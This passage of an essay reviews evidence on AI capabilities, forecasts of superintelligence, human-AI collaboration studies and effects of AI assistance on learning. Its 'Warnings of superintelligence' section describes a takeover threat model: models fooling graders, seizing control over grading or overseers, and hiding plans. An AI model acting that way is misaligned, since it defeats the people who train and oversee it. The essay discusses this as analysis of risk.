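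The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas close to the authors' own, then discarded them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. Over dozens of rounds of revision, AI reviewers told them the papers weren't good enough, often for the same reasons the authors later gave, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

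Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Rejection alone is weak evidence, because leading conferences reject most submissions. How the agents failed is more informative. A doctoral student who learned on the first day that an experiment was too small, and had five days and half the budget left, would run a bigger one. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

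Both models are now out of date, and newer ones seem better at this kind of work. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. But according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR rates the designs of some recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar".

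In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's November follow-up examines where the agents are still unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finished 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. So the intern can do some tasks that would take a researcher days, but when working alone it fails to finish more than half of the tasks of two to four hours.

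The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but at only 25 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. The low rate on programming is surprising if models are weak only where nobody can check the result, because engineers can run code and see whether it works. Large existing systems may be difficult for other reasons, such as unwritten requirements and changes that break distant parts of the code. Because success varies so much between tasks, someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a job needs to test it on that job.

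### Learning and physical work

A new employee learns on the job and makes fewer mistakes in the tenth week than in the first. Margondai and colleagues point out that models in use don't learn continuously in this way, and that training them on one new task after another can make them lose old abilities. An assistant's stored memory solves part of the problem. It can record that a tenant wants short letters, but the note doesn't make the model better at negotiating. Models also need far more material to learn from than people do. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train language models on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

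Robots are further behind than software. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at 12 per cent of real household tasks. An assistant can find a plumber, negotiate the price and explain the fault, but a person has to mend the boiler. This doesn't count against a forecast about mental work alone, but it does count against predictions that AI will replace people in the many jobs that combine thinking with using their hands.

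Margondai and colleagues note that the human lead has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next, and most of the other scores they cite for human advantages are from 2023 to 2025. So the kinds of AI weakness they list are a better guide to late 2026 than the scores.

### One scale or many

These results describe a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but guesses when it should admit ignorance and may give up its most ambitious research aims on the first day. There may be no answer to whether such a model is more intelligent than a person. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) criticises the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because "intelligence" and "generality" are contested ideas. It cites *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), in which the biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued against ranking people by a single number. People who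 do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general intelligence. Gould replied that the same scores can be described as several distinct abilities, so the pattern doesn't prove that one thing in the brain produces them.

Gould's argument about people remains controversial. It is more convincing for comparisons between people and machines, because abilities that usually go together in a person may not go together in a model. Suppose that skilled people score 100 on each of three abilities, and that a model scores 300 for finding proofs, 120 for factual knowledge and 40 for open-ended research. With equal weights, the model averages 153 and has surpassed people. If research counts for 80 per cent and the others for 10 per cent each, it scores 74 and has not. A model surpasses people under every weighting only if it scores higher on every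 ability. Kurzweil expects AI to match the most skilled humans "in most respects", and whether his forecast comes true could depend on which respects those are.

A single score can still be useful. Epoch's index predicts fairly well how a model will do on a range of benchmarks, which would be impossible if the model's abilities were unrelated. And even if the scale is flawed, an AI system could still surpass humans at one ability after another.

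### The case for slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. For two separate reasons, they still doubt that AI will soon remake society.

Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will take over AI research and improve itself. Most of the evidence for this comes from tasks whose results are easy to verify, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. If choosing a good question and recognising a dead end are essential to research, faster programming won't be enough to automate it. The rejected papers, from an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped run, are evidence of a gap, but a single experiment can't show that it is growing. Even if it is, AI could be improving quickly at open-ended tasks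 and faster still at verifiable ones.

Kapoor and colleagues' other reason would apply even if the gap closed. They expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects more than the technology does. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. The researchers also ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and how regulators might work differently. They criticise both people who treat present institutions as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Narayanan (2026) makes a similar point about employment in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

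This is a strong argument about how soon patients will benefit from AI, but it has little bearing on whether AI surpasses human intelligence. Even if a model were better than every living pharmacologist, trials could still delay its drugs by seven years. Personal assistants are also among the technologies that institutions slow down least, since a tenant with a phone can start asking one for advice without the approval a hospital needs for a new drug.

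Todd (2026), who writes about AI forecasting, rejects the argument about capability in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*. He thinks it confuses being worse at something with "not improving quickly". He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. Tasks differ in how hard they are to verify, so developers can use the same training methods on the harder ones, though more slowly, and some skill carries over from mathematics and programming. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but he expects another four years of current trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks.

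Part of Todd's evidence is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. To measure progress on philosophical arguments, someone must first decide which ones are good, and those judgments become the answer key. A model could learn to agree with the graders without getting better at finding arguments nobody has thought of. METR's improving ratings are less open to this objection because its staff judged whether new designs would be useful to them.

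### Warnings of superintelligence

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped establish modern neural networks, expects superintelligence sooner than people had thought and says nobody knows how to keep it under control. He spoke in Toronto in November 2026 at the lectures named after him, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). At the same event, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

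Christiano's worry starts with how developers train models. They want a model that helps people, but they can only reward high scores, and a model can sometimes get a high score by fooling the person or program that grades it. METR already has to screen its results for such tricks. A more capable model would be better at them. If it learned that gaining control over the grading, or over the people responsible for it, led to higher scores, developers might not notice until it was too late to stop it.

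On this view, the gap between verifiable and open-ended work is little reassurance, because a model can most easily appear to do well without actually doing so when its work is hard to check. AI also wouldn't need to surpass people at everything to take over. A system that was bad at repairing boilers and mediocre at choosing research questions could still be dangerous if it were good enough at breaking into computers, persuading people and hiding its plans. Slow institutions might limit how much power people give such a system, but they might also delay the response if it took more.

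Kapoor and colleagues allow for some risk. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one of them, and think that society's ability to withstand and recover from harm is the most neglected. That assumes people will be able to recover from harm caused by AI, which they might not be after the kind of takeover Christiano has in mind.

The two sides disagree about the next few years. Kapoor and colleagues expect models to keep setting records on verifiable tasks while agents struggle with long, messy projects, and large social effects to arrive no faster than organisations can change. Hinton expects systems that are generally more capable than people, and Christiano thinks they could take control before the end of 2029. Even then, Christiano's warning will be hard to judge, because "high risk" isn't a number, and three years could pass without a takeover even if the risk were 30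 per cent. Before that, researchers can check whether more capable models cheat their graders more often, and whether their cheating is harder to detect.

Evidence on the chasm could come sooner. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Fable 5. If the papers' authors start accepting the agents' work, Kapoor and colleagues will lose their best evidence that open-ended research is beyond AI. If the authors keep rejecting it for the same reasons, OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated researcher will look much too early.

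## Comparing the person with the assistant against each alone

As AI becomes better than people at more tasks, someone who uses it can produce much better work while contributing less and less to it. Measuring the person's contribution requires three scores: one for the person alone, one for the AI alone, and one for the two together. Many studies leave out the score for the AI alone, so they can show that people do better with AI but not whether the AI would have done better without them.

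### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation is the gain over the person alone. Synergy is the gain over whichever of the two does better alone:

augmentation = score of person with AI − score of person alone

synergy = score of person with AI − the higher of the two separate scores

Synergy can never be larger than augmentation, because synergy's baseline is at least as high. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from one research team. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with an AI that scored 73 per cent by itself. Augmentation was 14 percentage points and synergy was −4, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. When people identified birds in pictures, the AI again scored 73 per cent by itself, but people scored 81 per cent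 alone and 90 per cent with its help, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points.

The more useful measure depends on whether the AI could do the job alone. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital mainly needs to know about augmentation, which is whether the doctor does better with the AI than without it. If a tenant could send the assistant's letter exactly as drafted, synergy is more useful because it shows whether the tenant's changes improve the letter.

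### Two large reviews

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' g, roughly the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Average augmentation was 0.64, which means that the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it, if scores follow a bell curve. Average synergy was −0.23.

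The losses came where the AI was better at the task than people were, with synergy averaging −0.54, compared with +0.46 where people were better. In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task may also be better at telling when to trust the AI. Synergy was also negative for choosing between options (−0.27) and positive for creating content (+0.19), though the content figure is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

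Most of the AI systems in that review were simple classifiers, not language models, so it is best read as evidence about older systems. The same researchers have since reviewed studies of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find, read and combine the studies, which gave 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation averaged 0.53 and synergy −0.35. The two reviews share almost no studies, so the pattern isn't limited to older systems.

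The synergy figure is less certain than the augmentation figure, because only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments shrinks the synergy figure to −0.20. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The review also covers only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the newest models.

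### Medicine, writing and programming

In a 2024 trial that Margondai and colleagues describe, physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, and physicians without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. Augmentation was therefore about 2 points, and synergy was −16.

Later trials found bigger gains. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians worked with a version of GPT customised for collaboration. They scored 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI gave the first opinion, and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. But *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that the trial did not show the pair to be better than the AI alone. A trial on how to treat patients did not show this either, though physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer.

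*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 cases, or 87.5 per cent. Physicians with the AI therefore scored 11.8 points higher than physicians alone (augmentation) but 4.9 points lower than the AI alone (a synergy of −4.9). Someone who always knew whether to believe the physician or the AI would have scored 94 per cent. The physicians therefore had knowledge that the AI lacked, but they lost more by rejecting its correct answers than they gained by rejecting its wrong ones.

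For writing and programming, the best-known trials compare people with and without AI but do not test the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues report that AI improved the work of weaker writers most, and that 4,867 software developers completed 26 per cent more tasks with it. By contrast, 16 very experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI on projects they knew well, though they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Their tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but the developers' misjudgement is a good reason not to measure augmentation by asking people whether they feel more productive. The review describes no comparable trial for forecasting.

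### What people do when the assistant is wrong

When an assistant is usually right, it is hard to tell whether people are checking its answers. To address this, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, randomly varied when the assistant would be wrong. They were looking for cognitive surrender, in which a person, unlike in ordinary offloading, adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

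The three preregistered experiments and a small online replication included 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Everyone answered seven questions from a test in which the obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short, confident explanation. Those with the assistant opened the chat for just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

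People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. When the assistant was correct, people with access to it got 71.0 per cent right, a gain of 25 points. When it was wrong, they got 31.5 per cent right, a loss of 14.3 points, which the paper's abstract gives as 15. These averages include people who never opened the chat. Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence didn't fall significantly when people received more wrong answers.

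People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a two-minute reasoning test were more likely to reject them. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often and did better on the questions where the AI was wrong.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Frequent users are people who opened the chat at least twice.

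| Condition | Everyone, on a question without AI | Frequent users, AI right | Frequent users, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 30-second limit | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

Time pressure lowered every score, but frequent users who had a correct assistant and 30 seconds still did far better than people who had no assistant and unlimited time. Payment and feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so their results can't show which one helped.

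Payment and feedback also removed the benefit of having the assistant. Participants who received both, whether or not they used the assistant frequently, got 63.3 per cent right on average with it and 64.2 per cent without it. Those who received neither got 49.6 per cent right with it and 42.4 per cent without it. The assistant, which was wrong half the time, thus improved average accuracy only among people who weren't trying very hard.

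The experiments show less clearly how much people scrutinised the assistant's answers. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave classify 73.2 per cent of cases as surrender because the person gave the assistant's answer. But that answer was the tempting one, which many people would have given anyway, and others may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of the assistant's influence, because the experiments randomly assigned who had an assistant and when it was wrong. The puzzles are also designed to mislead. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

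### An assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time

Real assistants are seldom wrong half the time on questions like these. The results from the first experiment can be used to estimate what would happen with one that is right 95 per cent of the time:

0.95 × 71.0 + 0.05 × 31.5 = 69.0 per cent

Augmentation would be about 23 points (69.0 − 45.8), so people would do far better than without the assistant. Synergy would be −26 points (69.0 − 95), so they would still do far worse than if they had copied all its answers.

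The same calculation works for any level of assistant accuracy. Augmentation is positive when the assistant is right more than 36 per cent of the time. Synergy is positive only between 36 and 52 per cent, where the assistant is about as accurate as people working alone. Above 52 per cent, each improvement in the assistant raises the scores of people using it, but they fall further behind the assistant working alone.

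This assumes that people would consult and trust a better assistant just as they did this one. But they might ask it more often if they noticed how good it was, and anyone who always asked and always agreed would score 95 per cent. They might also become careless. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

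Surrender accounts for very little of the 26-point shortfall. When the assistant was right, people still got 29 per cent of the questions wrong. They opened the chat and rejected its correct answer on only about 4 per cent, so most of the other mistakes came from not consulting it. With a very accurate assistant, people in this experiment would make many more mistakes by ignoring it than by trusting it too much.

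### When checking adds accuracy

This supports the argument that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Shaw and Nave accept that argument, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal where a system is statistically superior. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) makes the same concession for well-defined tasks. It also quotes Nave's standard that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Always deferring can't meet that standard, because the person then makes every mistake the AI makes.

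Checking is worthwhile, as far as accuracy goes, if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Let a be the share of questions the AI gets right, r the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. Checking then adds accuracy if

(1 − a) × r > a × s

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, so r was about 34 per cent. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, so s was about 10 per cent. They were about three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, but the AI gave seven right answers for every wrong one, so they finished with 36 fewer correct answers than the AI alone. With the same r and s, they would have been more accurate than any AI that was right less than 76 per cent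 of the time.

As assistants improve, people therefore have to be more selective about overriding them to avoid making the results worse. If an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, someone who corrects a third of its mistakes still lowers overall accuracy if they also spoil 2 per cent of its right answers. But this calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. Checking a harmless-looking mole twice may be worth a few unnecessary biopsies if it prevents one missed cancer.

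Signs that an AI's answer is right can still mislead people. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most physicians who rated a question thought at least one of the AI's sources supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise. But when physicians had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. Someone who checks only whether a source agrees with the answer can miss that the source doesn't apply to the patient.

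Checking also requires people to notice that they don't know something. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who receive AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, so we don't know whether the effect is as strong with one that is usually right.

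### Combining what each knows

People can have useful knowledge even when overruling an AI does more harm than good. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because people and AI make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its mistake, and then the two diagnoses can't correct each other.

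Conversation may be another way to combine what the person and the assistant each know. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People averaged 55.5 per cent alone, and GPT-4o scored 71 per cent. Working with GPT-4o improved people's results by an estimated 24 percentage points, which would bring them to about 80 per cent. Riedl and Weidmann call this gain synergy, though by the definitions above it is augmentation. The pairs also did better than GPT-4o alone, which is synergy in the stricter sense. People improved even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer alone.

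This is the best evidence against the usual pattern. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice and explanations but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people working alone. Conversation may help because a person can point out a mistake, supply a missing step or ask for another approach. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, hidden instructions set the assistant's answer in advance, so conversation was much less likely to correct it.

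The people who worked best with AI also weren't always those who did best alone. People who were good at working out what information the AI had got more from it, but were no better at solving problems without it. But GPT-4o was only about 15 points ahead of the average person. If a model gets 95 per cent right, a conversation could add at most 5 points, and the person could easily lead it to replace more right answers than that with wrong ones.

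People might also learn when to trust an AI if they could find out when it had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Only 10 of them told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people received explanations from the AI, synergy averaged −0.31 without this feedback and +0.30 with it, though the true value of the second figure could be zero or slightly negative. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the result.

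Shaw and Nave varied feedback and payment together, and people became better at rejecting wrong answers. But that kind of feedback is rare outside experiments. For example, a tenant may learn that the landlord accepted a 6 per cent rent increase, but not whether a firmer letter would have reduced it to 4 per cent.

### What a person adds to an abler system

Each of these experiments sets a goal in advance, such as the correct diagnosis or the correct price for the ball, and measures how often people reach it. An assistant may be better than a tenant at predicting how the landlord will react, but whether saving money is worth a quarrel with someone who lives downstairs depends on what the tenant cares about. Margondai and colleagues separate setting goals from verifying answers, both of which people call judgement. Negative synergy is evidence that people are poor at verifying a stronger system's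 answers, but it isn't evidence against letting them set the goals.

The tenant may also know facts that the assistant can't look up. If the landlord mentioned on the stairs that 8 per cent would be enough, the tenant will probably improve the letter more by telling the assistant this than by rewriting the second paragraph. The experiments mostly exclude this kind of contribution too, since the person and the AI usually see the same question.

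Some indirect evidence supports dividing the work this way. In their 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found higher augmentation and synergy when people and AI did different parts of a task. Those studies may have differed in other ways, and the parts weren't necessarily goals and answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate parts in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but with so few results the true average could easily be zero.

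Goals and answers are also hard to separate. A tenant who wrongly believes that the landlord can evict them next month may decide that keeping the peace matters more than the rent. If that belief came from the assistant, deferring to the assistant on a question of law has also changed what the tenant asks for. Accuracy scores can't measure whether that choice is still the tenant's own, which is a question about autonomy. The tenant also needs to understand the finished letter well enough to judge whether it asks for the right thing, and that ability may weaken if the assistant writes every letter.

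## Testing what people can do once the assistant is taken away

A tenant who has sent twenty letters drafted by an assistant may have become better at writing letters by reading good examples, or worse because they never had to find the words themselves. To find out which, someone has to measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without an assistant.

To test what people can do without AI, researchers can randomly assign them to practise with or without it, then give both groups the same test without AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a gap on the test that is too large to be chance must come from how they practised. Comparing people who already use AI a lot with people who don't isn't enough, because those who find a task hard may be more likely to ask for help.

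The useful comparison is between the two groups' scores on the test taken without the AI, because a drop in the AI group's scores after the AI is removed may only reflect the loss of its help.

### Thirteen minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used this design with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and ending with three-step calculations. Just over half had a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so users could get a solution just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the same three problems without help. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend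 on their answers.

People who had previously had access to the assistant solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout. Those who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

These figures probably exaggerate the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, because they wanted to study people who could do basic fractions. Someone who couldn't do fractions would fail the practice problems alone but could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The researchers therefore removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

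If the two groups began with the same share of weak or inattentive people, about 44 such people were still in the AI group when it took the test. If all 44 got every test problem wrong, the other 141 must have solved about 75 per cent of them, slightly more than the control group. In this worst case, the uneven exclusions could explain the whole gap.

Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment, with 667 people, to deal with this. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, 11.7 per cent of the AI group and 12.9 per cent of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems, then took it away before the test so that both groups lost something. The AI group solved 71 per cent and the control group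 77 per cent, which narrowed the gap from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7, was small enough to be chance.

The third experiment used reading instead of arithmetic. The 201 participants compared pairs of short texts from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. After five questions with or without AI, they all answered three without it. The AI group got 76 per cent right, compared with 89 per cent for the control group. The AI group also skipped 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 1 per cent for the control group, where a skip included any answer given in under five seconds. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 168 people remained after exclusions and each answered just three test questions, but it doesn't seem to be limited to fractions.

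People don't forget how to add fractions in 13 minutes, but these participants did lose some of their willingness to try. Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as unsolved, and skipping accounts for about half of the gap in each experiment. They suggest that getting answers within seconds makes ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The participants might have tried harder if money had been at stake.

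Missed practice may explain the rest of the difference between the groups. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice. The control group had to try it themselves then, while many people in the AI group probably copied the answer.

### Answers and hints

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The last column compares each group's test score with its own score on the three easy problems at the start.

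| Use of the assistant | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group, no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

The losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers, but people chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't show that asking for hints is safe. The third row shows how misleading comparisons between these self-selected groups can be. People who never used the assistant had practised in much the same way as the control group, yet they did 12 points better. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start, in ways that three easy problems didn't reveal. Those who asked for answers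 may likewise have been bored or in a hurry, and might have skipped problems in any case.

To learn whether hints protect people, researchers have to decide at random who gets them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that came close to this, with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a third group had no AI.

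During practice, pupils using GPT Base got grades 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and those using GPT Tutor got grades 127 per cent higher. On a later test without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. A pupil who would otherwise have scored 60 out of 100 would score about 50.

GPT Tutor largely prevented the loss but didn't produce a gain. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who used GPT Tutor had the same test scores as those who had practised on their own. A teacher who looked only at the practice grades would have ranked GPT Tutor first and practice without AI last, even though the pupils who used GPT Base did worst on the test.

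### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among people who could already program. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining Trio's main ideas.

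The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper reports the gap as 17 per cent, and Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research, gives averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could be chance, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. Four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

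The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors while working, while those with AI had run into only one. Some of those errors come from misunderstanding how Trio schedules its operations, so a programmer can't fix them without learning the idea the quiz later tests. Shen and Tamkin think this is why the group without AI learned more.

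The researchers also used screen recordings to identify six ways of working with the assistant. The four people who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Two people who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Groups this small can't support firm conclusions, and again people chose their own approach. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, which suggests that effort helps only if it goes into understanding.

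In an earlier pilot, about 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. This is a problem for all research of this kind, because researchers end up partly comparing AI users with other AI users and may miss a real effect. Shen and Tamkin solved it by switching to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens.

### When people learn more with AI

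Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with a similar design. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Nobody could use AI on the test that followed, or on a second test and essay about a week later.

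On the first test, students without AI got 56.3 per cent right, and those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 points higher. A week later, students without AI got 50.0 per cent, and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher. The second gain is less certain, since a gap at least that large would appear about 7 per cent of the time if AI made no difference. But some of the first gain may come from cheating, which did not happen on the second test. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules on the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain nearly in half.

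The most likely reason the results differ is that people had different goals. The Middlebury students knew their main task was to learn the topic, and they earned lottery tickets for correct answers. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Liu and colleagues also paid participants the same amount whatever their score. None of these trials varied only the goal, so this explanation is still a guess.

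How the students used ChatGPT fits it, though. They most often asked it to explain concepts, and the AI group spent less of its time writing and more of it reading and searching. Only 9 per cent of the AI users had it do the work for them. Graders rated those students' essays far above the control group's, but the advantage had disappeared a week later, when the students wrote without AI.

Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments, including Bastani and colleagues' trial, that randomly assigned learners to be steered towards explanations, hints or note-taking. The steering raised later test scores in four of the six. This is better evidence for hints than the comparison in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, because the learners didn't choose their own group. It is harder to know what people do when nobody steers them. In surveys of science and engineering students cited by *Examining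 Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), 54 per cent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent as a shortcut to answers.

Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments on learning with AI. That would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 past seven or eight classmates. Many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary chatbot.

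Well-designed AI tutors have compared well with human teaching in some trials. In a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues, students in a university physics course learned more from an AI tutor built by researchers than from active learning in class. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 people, in which learning gains in mathematics were 17 per cent with hints written by ChatGPT and under 2 per cent with no help. Hints written by human tutors produced gains that were not significantly different from those with ChatGPT's hints. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages and approved the vast majority without edits. The researchers saw immediate benefits but say that measuring lasting effects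 on learning will require a different kind of study.

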